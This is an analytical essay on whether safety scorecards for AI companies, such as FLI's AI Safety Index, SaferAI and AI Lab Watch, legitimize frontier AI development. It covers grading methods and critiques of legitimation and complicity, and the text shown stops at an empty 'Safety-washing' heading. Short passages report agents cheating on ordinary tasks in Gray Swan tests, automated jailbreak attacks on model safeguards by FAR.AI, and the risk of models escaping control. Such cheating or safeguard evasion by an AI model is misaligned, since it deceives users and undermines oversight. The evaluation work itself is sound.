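# Whether grading and ranking AI companies' safety practices legitimizes frontier AI development

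## AI company scorecards and the objection to them

Several organisations outside the AI industry publish scorecards, which grade AI companies on the same list of safety practices. One is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July 2026 the index ranked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first among nine companies. In November FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which contains the words "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

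The two verdicts can both be true. The top-ranked company in July received a C+, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that one can be the best of the alternatives and still insufficient. But a ranking may also make building these systems look respectable. If it does, people who want the building to stop have a reason not to publish one, however accurate it is.

### The companies, the danger and the paperwork

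A frontier developer is a company building AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Deciding which companies are near enough takes judgment. For the July edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) started from a public leaderboard of model performance, considered which companies were still investing in new frontier systems, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It selected Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. The Oxford memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines "frontier AI" by potential harm rather than rank, as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

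The worst outcome critics fear is human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a long list of signatories, places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as one the whole world should work to reduce. Extinction could result from misuse, for instance if someone makes a biological weapon with an AI system's help, or from loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Much of the worry in 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Their capabilities could then grow faster than people can check them.

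Some people who hold this fear work at the companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 with a warning about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (quoted in Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). That figure is one person's judgement and is not based on measurement. Still, anyone who believes something like it may find it strange that the same company earns marks for its whistleblowing policy.

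The companies' main public answer to these fears is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI has a preparedness framework and Google DeepMind has a frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy should work, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first sets its risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it would accept. It then chooses one measure of the danger and one of its protections. For example, the first could be how much a model helps novices with a hazardous laboratory task, and the second could be the share of such requests that its filters block. If the first measure crosses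 a threshold set in advance, the second has to reach its own threshold. If the company cannot achieve this, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

Actual frameworks fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve of them and found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as pausing. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each since weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as their systems neared agreed danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

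### Why outsiders grade the companies

Each company writes its own safety framework and decides how much of its testing to disclose, and few customers, reporters or legislators will read nine companies' documents side by side. A grade gives them a usable summary from someone the company does not employ. It can also put pressure on companies that lag behind. Once one company commits to an outside audit, for example, its rivals can less easily claim that audits are impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51% on their scale, while the median company scored 18%. They expect grades to push companies to improve partly because companies care what recruits and regulators think of them.

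The law has begun to rely on the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the European Union, companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice must submit a framework to the AI Office. Outside assessments can help regulators see whether a framework meets the requirements and where the requirements have gaps. Good conduct by companies can also support regulation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark commended Anthropic and OpenAI for standing up for human control over lethal weapons and asked lawmakers to turn such limits into law so that they would not depend on a company's internal policy.

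Outsiders cannot easily tell how much pressure the grades put on companies. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark says that FLI's survey of the companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and takes the response rate as a sign that they care. He chairs FLI, so he has an interest in the survey seeming influential. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. xAI, which had answered before, did not answer and dropped from fourth place to seventh.

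FLI's index comes out twice a year and gives companies letter grades from a panel of outside experts. Zach Stein-Perlman started the website AI Lab Watch, alone and without funding, to collect information on what AI companies should do for safety and what they actually do. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk and now focuses on their published frameworks. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk (Chow, 2024). SaferAI's staff also wrote the assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

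The graders themselves are not always comfortable with the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version of the site, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and that there was no obvious way to play them down without losing what they convey. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, about the first version of the site, Stein-Perlman explained that the original goal had involved getting attention and that the project was not on track to get it. A scorecard can't put pressure on companies unless people notice it, and a simple ranking is much easier to notice than a collection of information, but the ranking is also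 what critics object to.

### Reformist and abolitionist critics

A reformist critic may think frontier developers' current practices are dreadful, but presses them to make a list of changes while development continues. The scorecards are full of such changes. Stelling and colleagues attach a suggested improvement to every score they give, 780 in all, and FLI's advice to Anthropic in July included restoring its pause commitments and replacing vague danger thresholds with numbers.

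Abolitionist critics hold that frontier development should stop, at least until someone shows it to be safe, no matter how well a company behaves. The campaign group PauseAI is named for this demand. An October 2025 statement similarly called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A better framework or a stricter audit does not answer this objection, because it is to frontier development itself and would apply even to a company with perfect marks.

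The people and documents do not all fit the definitions neatly. One of the 37 indicators in FLI's index is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement, so a scorecard meant to encourage better practice also covers companies' positions on a ban. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, sat on the panel that graded the companies in July and signed the statement against Anthropic in November. Constantin found that the signatories of that statement included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, so signing it does not show that someone is an abolitionist.

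### The objection and the reply

The objection is that ranking companies on how carefully they build something treats building it as acceptable. A restaurant's hygiene score, for example, assumes that the restaurant may serve food and rates only how clean the kitchen is. Abolitionists think frontier development should not happen at all. To them, a list with Anthropic at the top suggests that there is a responsible way to do it and that Anthropic has come closest to finding it. A graduate choosing an employer may take that as a reason to join, and an investor may take it as a reason to buy shares. Investors put more than $81 billion into Anthropic's public offering, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This effect is called legitimation, which means making an activity seem acceptable, or making it easier to continue, in the eyes of people whose support it needs. Tegmark accompanied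 the July grades with a warning that the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. On the abolitionist's view, the warning does not cancel the ranking. It may even help the company in first place, since praise counts for more when it comes from somebody so plainly alarmed.

The simplest reply is that refusing to grade companies hides real differences between them and removes pressure to improve. In July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no published safety framework at DeepSeek, while Anthropic had a comparatively detailed framework with commitments to outside audits. If nobody independent reports this, a careless company can describe itself in the same reassuring words as a careful one, and it has less reason to change. The companies would also keep building without grades, since none of them needs one to train a model.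 The grades were also low, with no company above C+ and three failing. An abolitionist can accept all of this and still think that publishing it as a ranking helps the top company more than the public. That disagreement is partly about what a ranking implies and partly about how people respond to one.

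## What a safety grade measures

A scorecard can report a rank, a comparative score, an absolute grade, or a pass or fail against a risk tolerance. Each implies something different, but people tend to mistake one for another.

A rank shows only the order of the companies. Anthropic ranked first in July and OpenAI second, but both could be excellent or both appalling. A comparative score also shows how far apart the companies are, but it still measures them against each other, for instance against the best practice that any of them has adopted. An absolute grade measures a company against a fixed standard, whatever the other companies do. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes absolute grades. An assessor grades a company's safety framework on seven criteria, from A for the gold standard down to F, and in principle every company could get an F.

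A pass-or-fail grade based on a risk tolerance measures how dangerous a company's systems are, while the other three mostly measure how well a company does its safety work. The company passes if the estimated probability that its systems will cause a catastrophe is below the tolerance.

A safety grade can be comparative, absolute or a measure of risk, and one kind can change when another does not. If every company halved its safety testing, their ranks and comparative scores would stay the same, but their absolute grades would fall. If testing did not change but the models became far more dangerous, a company could keep its absolute grade, because it would still do everything on the grader's list, but still go from passing to failing on risk.

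An abolitionist critic cares mostly about whether a company's risk is acceptable, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI and AI Lab Watch don't try to judge. That would be hard to judge because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of harm, and a grader would also have to decide how much of the total risk from AI to attribute to any one company.

### How FLI arrives at a C+

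For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, using public documents, news reports and a 35-question company survey. Its staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's strategy for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers.

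Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, although not every expert graded every domain. FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base the existential safety grade almost entirely on a company's strategy while another gave more credit for published research. FLI converted the letters to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses. It averaged the reviewers' marks to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought the company mediocre or that half thought it good and half thought it terrible.

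| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

According to FLI, the grading scales use absolute performance standards, not relative rankings. The results fit that description, since no company got an A, and grading on a curve would have given at least one. But FLI left much of the standard to the reviewers' own judgement. It gave them a summary of what European and American state laws require, but only as background. Reviewers probably also make some comparisons when they mark nine companies side by side. One, for example, called Alibaba Cloud's performance on safety benchmarks "stronger than expected".

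The published documents are not entirely consistent. The full report's table gives OpenAI a C, but the text beside it gives a C+. OpenAI's score is 2.28, just below 2.3, the value of a C+. On existential safety, the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary includes the sentence "No company exceeds C-", but the highest mark in the table above it is a D+. The sentence is true, but most readers would take it to mean that some company got a C-.

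The OpenAI discrepancy seems to come from rounding, since the letters in the table fit a rule of always rounding down. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would have failed. Rounding down is acceptable, but it produces two of the findings that make the index look severe, that no company got above a C+ and that three failed.

The ranking is more robust at the top than in the middle. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, a gap that a single reviewer could have reversed by marking Alibaba one full letter higher in one domain. Letter grades can also hide differences between companies. FLI reports that OpenAI now leads on risk assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain in the table.

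### What averaging does

FLI's overall score is compensatory, meaning that a high mark in one area makes up for a low mark in another. Anthropic's six grades, with their values on FLI's scale, were a C+ (2.3) for risk assessment, a B- (2.7) for current harms, a B- (2.7) for safety frameworks, a D+ (1.3) for existential safety, a B (3.0) for governance and a B+ (3.3) for information sharing. These values average 2.55. The published score of 2.66 is slightly higher because FLI averaged the exact domain scores before rounding them to letters.

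Anthropic's grades in the five domains other than existential safety average 2.80, a B-. Including existential safety, the domain that deals most directly with human extinction, lowers its score by about a quarter of a point. If the panel had given Anthropic zero in that domain, its overall score would have fallen to about 2.4, which is still a C+ and still first place. A company with straight As in the other five domains and an F in existential safety would get a B+.

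A different rule would give each company the grade of its weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six would fail. Existential safety is the weakest domain, or tied for weakest, at all nine companies, so each company's overall grade would be its existential safety grade, shown in the last column of the table.

If a safety grade is meant to show whether an AI company can keep control of what it builds, a clear whistleblowing policy can't make up for having no plan for doing so. A driving test is somewhat similar. Good parking doesn't make up for running a red light, because the examiner is judging whether the candidate is safe to let onto the road.

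FLI's averaging has some merit, though. The domains are related: a whistleblowing policy might help the public learn that a company is losing control of its models, and outside testing might catch a dangerous model before release. The weakest-domain rule also discards a lot of information. It gives Meta and Mistral the same F, although Meta publishes a safety framework with some serious analysis of threats and Mistral publishes no framework. Under that rule, a company with an F in existential safety couldn't raise its grade by improving in other domains. The average is therefore more useful to a reformist critic, who wants to reward each improvement.

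Strong work can also offset weak work within a single domain, where readers can't separate the two with arithmetic. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". By FLI's account, those three scored above the rest in existential safety only because they had done more safety research and supported more outside researchers. The D+ therefore averages something like a fail on strategy with a decent mark on research. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", which sounds closer to a fail than to a D+.

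If companies had to pass on existential safety to pass overall, the results would depend on where the pass mark was set. American universities generally count anything above an F as a pass. By that standard, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass and the other six companies would fail. Many university courses require a C before a student can take the next one. If the pass mark were a C, all nine companies would fail and there would be no ranking to publish.

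Most people might well want a company to need more than a C on avoiding human extinction. But FLI has not set a pass mark, and even if it did, a letter grade could not replace a risk tolerance, because a C on this scale does not correspond to any particular probability of catastrophe.

### Percentages from AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's site, used weighted percentages instead of letter grades. Stein-Perlman grouped recommended actions into categories and scored how far each company had taken them. In a July 2025 version of the site (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Anthropic scored 35% for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero. Another category covered planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind scored 26%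 in that category, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%, while OpenAI, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek scored zero.

Like Stein-Perlman, Anders Lindström had doubts about the numbers, and asked in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post announcing the new scorecard what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered. A score of 37% literally means that a company earned 37% of the points available for the actions on the list, and the author decides how many points each action is worth. It does not necessarily mean that the company has removed 37% of the danger, because the last few actions might matter more than all the others together.

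A commenter, habryka, who had done some of the site's design, defended the numbers more modestly, as a way to help readers find the interesting parts. These are usually where the companies differ most or where a score is very high or very low. That seems right to me, and it fits the planning scores. The zeros in that row are easier to interpret than the 26%, because a zero means Stein-Perlman found nothing worth crediting.

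According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the site's last update was on September 15, 2025. FLI's index still uses the site's list of companies' safety research and adds newer papers to it.

SaferAI's ratings are narrower but more detailed. Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' published safety frameworks and scored each on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% if it does not mention the criterion to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a vague one. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

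These are absolute grades against a standard that the graders call aspirational and deliberately set out of reach. For comparison, they also scored an imaginary company that copies the best of its peers. In risk analysis, which covers risk tolerances and danger thresholds, OpenAI and the imaginary company both scored 28%. OpenAI did about as well as it could relative to its peers but still did badly against the standard.

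SaferAI and FLI rank companies differently further down the list. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas FLI puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording. Other scorecards also credit safety research and technical reports, where Google DeepMind is stronger. FLI's panel also put Google DeepMind ahead on safety frameworks alone, using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though Google DeepMind had updated its framework by then. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its policy that earned 34%.

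G42, an AI company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score so that readers can check it. Even so, it shows that the field is small enough for the same few people to write the standards, advise companies on meeting them and grade the results. Several scorecards put Anthropic at or near the top, but because FLI borrows evidence and indicators from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the graders had worked separately.

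SaferAI comes closest to assessing risk tolerance, but it checks whether a company has stated one, not whether the stated level is acceptable. A company can state its tolerance as, for example, a number of deaths from a biological attack. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not whether they are good. Read literally, the risk tolerance criterion could give a high score to a company that announced it would accept a one in ten chance of killing everybody. Such an announcement would at least be useful, since the public could object to it. A company that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly through the precautions it takes, but outsiders have little to argue with.

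### Testing the models instead

Other organisations test the models directly instead of reviewing companies' documents. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how well the safeguards on four leading models resist people who want help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the researchers ran the same automated attacks on each model and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works reliably. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold. Two models resisted every attack the researchers tried, while the safeguards on the other two could be broken at low cost.

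Cost is in some ways a better unit than a letter grade, because it has a meaning outside the leaderboard and a company can't raise it by writing a longer policy. But a cost doesn't show how much protection is enough, so FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It based the standard entirely on defences that other developers already use. This makes the standard hard to dismiss as impractical, but it also means that if no company has a defence against some type of attack, the standard doesn't require one, however dangerous the attack is.

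FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure. It shows only that the model matches current industry practice. Failing is more informative because it shows that the model has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods.

FAR.AI also applies a kind of weakest-domain rule to the whole industry. Someone whose request one model refuses can try another, so the public's protection against misuse depends heavily on the least secure model that is capable enough to help. This is a reason to publish the comparison, since it shows which company's model that is. It also means that the best company's score is a poor guide to how safe the public is.

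By December 2026 the security company Gray Swan was publishing measurements of how AI agents behave when they work for a user. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models. One test measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%. A single grade for Google DeepMind would hide the difference between these two models.

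Lindström's question has an answer in this case at least, since 8.0% means that the agent cheated in about one run in twelve. But nobody has settled how much cheating is tolerable. If a company's agents did a million similar tasks and cheated at the 0.8% rate, they would cheat 8,000 times, which could be a nuisance or a disaster depending on the tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index of this type on December 1. It scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and tests whether the refusals hold when users try common tricks. Like Gray Swan's tests, it covers the behaviour of finished models. Such tests can't show whether a company would stop training if it saw signs of danger, or whether its employees could safely warn anyone. FLI's index includes some model benchmarks and also covers these questions about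 companies, but its evidence on them is mostly what companies have written down.

### What graders cannot check

Companies decide what to disclose, which limits every scorecard that grades their practices. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify company disclosures and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that just publishes little. Some important information is missing altogether. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute's index can't measure it directly. The institute also warns that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

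This favors companies that publish a lot. Anthropic's best mark was the B+ for information sharing, where one indicator is whether the company answered FLI's own survey. The overall grade combines openness with safety, although a company can be open without being safe. Openness is still valuable, because outsiders can't check a company that hides everything.

The graders also depend on companies' own tests. FLI's reviewers found that almost no company has its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and that developers pay some of the outside testers who do get access. Companies may also use models internally before outsiders see them. OpenAI told FLI that some external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. If the main danger is a model that escapes control while helping to build its successor, a test before public release could come too late.

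With so little verification, grades could be wrong in either direction. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with strong private practices but a thin document would score too low, while one with detailed promises but poor follow-through would score too high. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had committed to publish in its own framework.

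I think grades are more likely to err in the companies' favour than against them, at least for those that publish a lot. Where FLI's reviewers could compare a company's policy with its conduct, the policy often looked better. They judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Publishing grades may widen the gap between policy and conduct. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, and a grader who reads only the commitments would reward them for it.

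## What it would mean for a grade to legitimize frontier development

People who object that a safety grade legitimizes frontier development can mean at least five things. They may mean that the grader says building these systems is acceptable, or only implies it. They may mean that readers come to accept it, or that public debate shifts from whether to build the systems to how to build them. Or they may mean that the grader shares the blame for what the companies do. A scorecard can do some of these without the others. For example, the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) contains no claim that frontier development is acceptable, but it could still make people more willing to accept it.

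### Saying it and suggesting it

A building permit explicitly allows the owner to build. FLI's scorecard doesn't give AI companies that kind of permission, because FLI could add, without contradicting or changing any grade, that nobody should build frontier AI. Some of its reviewers came close to saying this when they described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two top-ranked companies, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control".

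A grader can also suggest that something is acceptable without stating it. A guidebook that ranks a town's beaches for swimming suggests that people may swim there, unless it includes a shark warning. Whether a grade suggests approval depends on what a sensible reader would infer from the whole document, including any warnings.

FLI's index gives a mixed result on this test. In July FLI made 30 recommendations to the nine companies, and none was to stop building. A reader could infer that a company that followed them all would be doing everything that could reasonably be asked. But FLI also wrote that even the strongest performers "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations", and it urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pledges to pause. Those passages make it hard to infer that the companies are safe enough now, but they are less likely to stop a reader from inferring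 that the companies could become safe enough by following the recommendations, a claim many abolitionists doubt.

### What audiences come to accept

Many sociologists start from the definition of legitimacy in Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* quotes it as a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some social system of norms and beliefs. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people think, so no document can have it by itself. People can also be wrong about what is proper, as they were in the many societies where slavery was legitimate in this sense.

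The way to test whether grades legitimize frontier development is to ask people about it, or watch what they do, before and after they see the grades. Reading the scorecard more closely won't help, because a grader may add a warning to every page and still make frontier development more acceptable if most people only hear which company ranked first.

Suchman distinguishes three forms of legitimacy, and a scorecard could plausibly produce any of them. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. An investor, for example, might accept frontier development because a well-graded company looks less likely to end up in court. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when a graduate decides that the top-ranked company is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy means people take something for granted. Someone who reads about the grades twice a year may come to see frontier AI as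 one more industry, with better and worse companies, and stop wondering whether it should exist.

Low grades offer some protection against giving frontier development moral legitimacy, but probably not against giving it cognitive legitimacy. For example, people who read terrible reviews of an airline rarely question whether airlines should exist.

It also matters whether people accept a company or a particular thing it does. Josh Boyd, a communication scholar, separates these two kinds of legitimacy. People may worry about a company's new food additive, for instance, without questioning the company's right to exist. Similarly, someone could admire Anthropic as an employer and still think nobody should build superintelligence. An abolitionist would worry about that admiration mainly because it might spread to building superintelligence, or because the company could use it to recruit people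 and win over politicians.

### From whether to build to how to build

A scorecard might also lead journalists and legislators to focus on which company has the better whistleblowing policy, leaving them less time to consider whether any company should be developing frontier AI.

Critics have made this argument mostly against organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, rather than those that grade companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), a post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, starts from the principle that a company whose research might kill everyone should have to prove that it won't. The adviser argues that outside testing reverses this burden, so that the company carries on unless somebody else can show that a particular model is dangerous. *Shifting the burden of proof* contains the same complaint, that if testers find no evidence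 of danger, people assume the model is safe.

The testers do not claim this. The adviser's post quotes a disclaimer from the British government's AI Security Institute that its goal "is not to designate any system as “safe.”" But the adviser reports from experience that people take the testers' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that the situation is not urgent. The adviser searched the organisations' websites for "extinction" and found no results for the British institute, two for METR and one for Apollo. This is fairly weak evidence because it shows what the testers publish, not what anyone concludes from it. An organisation might also leave extinction out because its tests don't measure it.

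Commenters on the post reasonably replied that a law restricting AI companies needs someone who can check compliance, and that it is easier to pass if such organisations already exist. One commenter compared this to American drug regulation. At first people could sell whatever they liked, then the government introduced weak rules, and in 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, it made manufacturers prove that their drugs were safe and effective. The commenter attributed the 1962 change to both the outcry and the groundwork laid by earlier regulations, and expected evaluations to be part of any adequate system of rules for AI. The commenter had some sympathy for a pause but thought one unlikely.

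One could test whether a scorecard shifts the agenda by comparing what reporters and legislators discuss before and after it appears. The content of FLI's index gives a hint. FLI describes it as an assessment of "how responsibly" companies develop and deploy advanced systems, and only one of its 37 indicators, on the call to prohibit superintelligence, is directly about whether to build them. Still, a scorecard without that indicator would raise the question even less, and people who come for the ranking may learn that the call exists.

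### Complicity

The last charge is that the grader is complicit in frontier development. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of their book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect is not complicit, even if the association looks bad.

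Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply this account to doctors in fertility clinics that push expensive, unproven extras. The contribution must not be involuntary or accidental. The person must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, both that their actions contribute and that what they contribute to is wrong. The person doesn't need to share the wrongdoer's aims.

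Graders publish voluntarily, and they can hardly claim to be unaware that grades may help the companies. But the condition about knowing that the activity is wrong, oddly, leaves the graders who most want development to stop most exposed to the charge. An abolitionist who grades companies easily meets this condition, while a reformist who sincerely thinks frontier development is acceptable meets it only if development is wrong and they ought to have known that.

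How much blame follows is another matter. Joseph Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula from the book:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on how voluntary the act was and what the person knew. Badness is how wrong the main act is. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential the help was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone can reverse it. A grader who wants development to stop shares no purpose with the companies, so the second half of the sum is zero. The first half multiplies a potentially enormous badness, a serious risk of human extinction, by a contribution that is probably tiny, since the companies would build frontier AI without grades. The formula therefore doesn't settle much, but it does explain why two people who agree that a scorecard barely helps the companies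 could disagree about whether that matters.

Complicity also doesn't mean someone acted wrongly overall. Stanbury and colleagues explain that a complicit person is blameworthy only as far as the complicity goes. That person owes a response, which could mean challenging the situation, reducing their part in it or openly justifying it. FLI arguably does some of this when it publishes warnings with its grades.

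*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a 2013 review of their book, retells the book's opening case. Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, had just given a medical talk in a war-torn country when a young soldier asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether this made her complicit. She had advised him on how to do something terrible a little less harmfully, and plainly had not given him permission to do it. An abolitionist who tells a company to improve its safety testing is in a somewhat similar position. Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity may sometimes be the best option in a bad situation.

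Gregory Mellema defines complicity differently. In his account, which *An ethical defense of safer supply* uses to discuss services for drug users, a person can be complicit by enabling, facilitating or condoning a harm. Enabling means supplying a key ingredient, even if the wrongdoer could have got it from someone else. A grade is hardly a key ingredient of an AI model, but grading could facilitate development by making it easier to recruit staff, or condone it by implying approval. For Lepora and Goodin, condoning counts as complicity only if it actually or potentially contributes to the wrong, so publishing a scorecard that could not influence anyone would not be complicity.

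### The objection as an argument

Most of the practical worry about scorecards fits into one argument:

1. A scorecard presents some developers as better than others on safety.
2. Audiences take this as approval of the company or of frontier development.
3. Approval brings staff, money, customers and political influence.
4. These gains outweigh the pressure and information that the scorecard supplies.

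The argument's conclusion is that grading advances frontier development on net. The argument depends on what audiences do, so FLI can't answer it by pointing out that it never called frontier development acceptable. The accuracy of the grades doesn't answer it either, because an accurate ranking could have all these effects.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
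| 1. Some developers look better | Conceptual: it follows from what a ranking is | A scorecard that only passes or fails companies, and fails them all |
| 2. Audiences see approval | Partly conceptual (what a comparison implies), mostly empirical (what people take from it) | People who see the ranking are no readier to accept the company or frontier development than people who see the same facts unranked |
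| 3. Approval brings resources | Empirical | Job applications, investment, sales and political access stay the same when approval rises or falls |
| 4. The gains outweigh the benefits | Empirical, plus a judgement about how to compare them | Grades lead companies to make changes that reduce the danger by more than the extra resources increase it |

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Nobody can observe how the same nine companies would have acted without scorecards. Weighing an extra hundred engineers against a better whistleblowing policy also requires a common unit. The natural one would be the effect of each on the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that reliably.

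The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the third premise. Suppose the July index persuades a hundred engineers to join Anthropic. Frontier development gains a hundred people if they would otherwise have designed medical software, but none if they would otherwise have gone to xAI. The argument needs enough cases in which people come from outside the field, or some reason to think that moving people to the leading company speeds up the whole field.

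Someone who thinks frontier development is acceptable can accept the first three premises and see no harm. If the more careful company attracts better staff and more customers, the scorecard has worked as its makers hoped, because the other companies now have a reason to be more careful too. The argument is therefore mostly about tactics. It should worry people who already think development should stop or at least slow down, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to become an abolitionist. A reformist might separately worry that approval would make companies complacent.

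### Safety-washing

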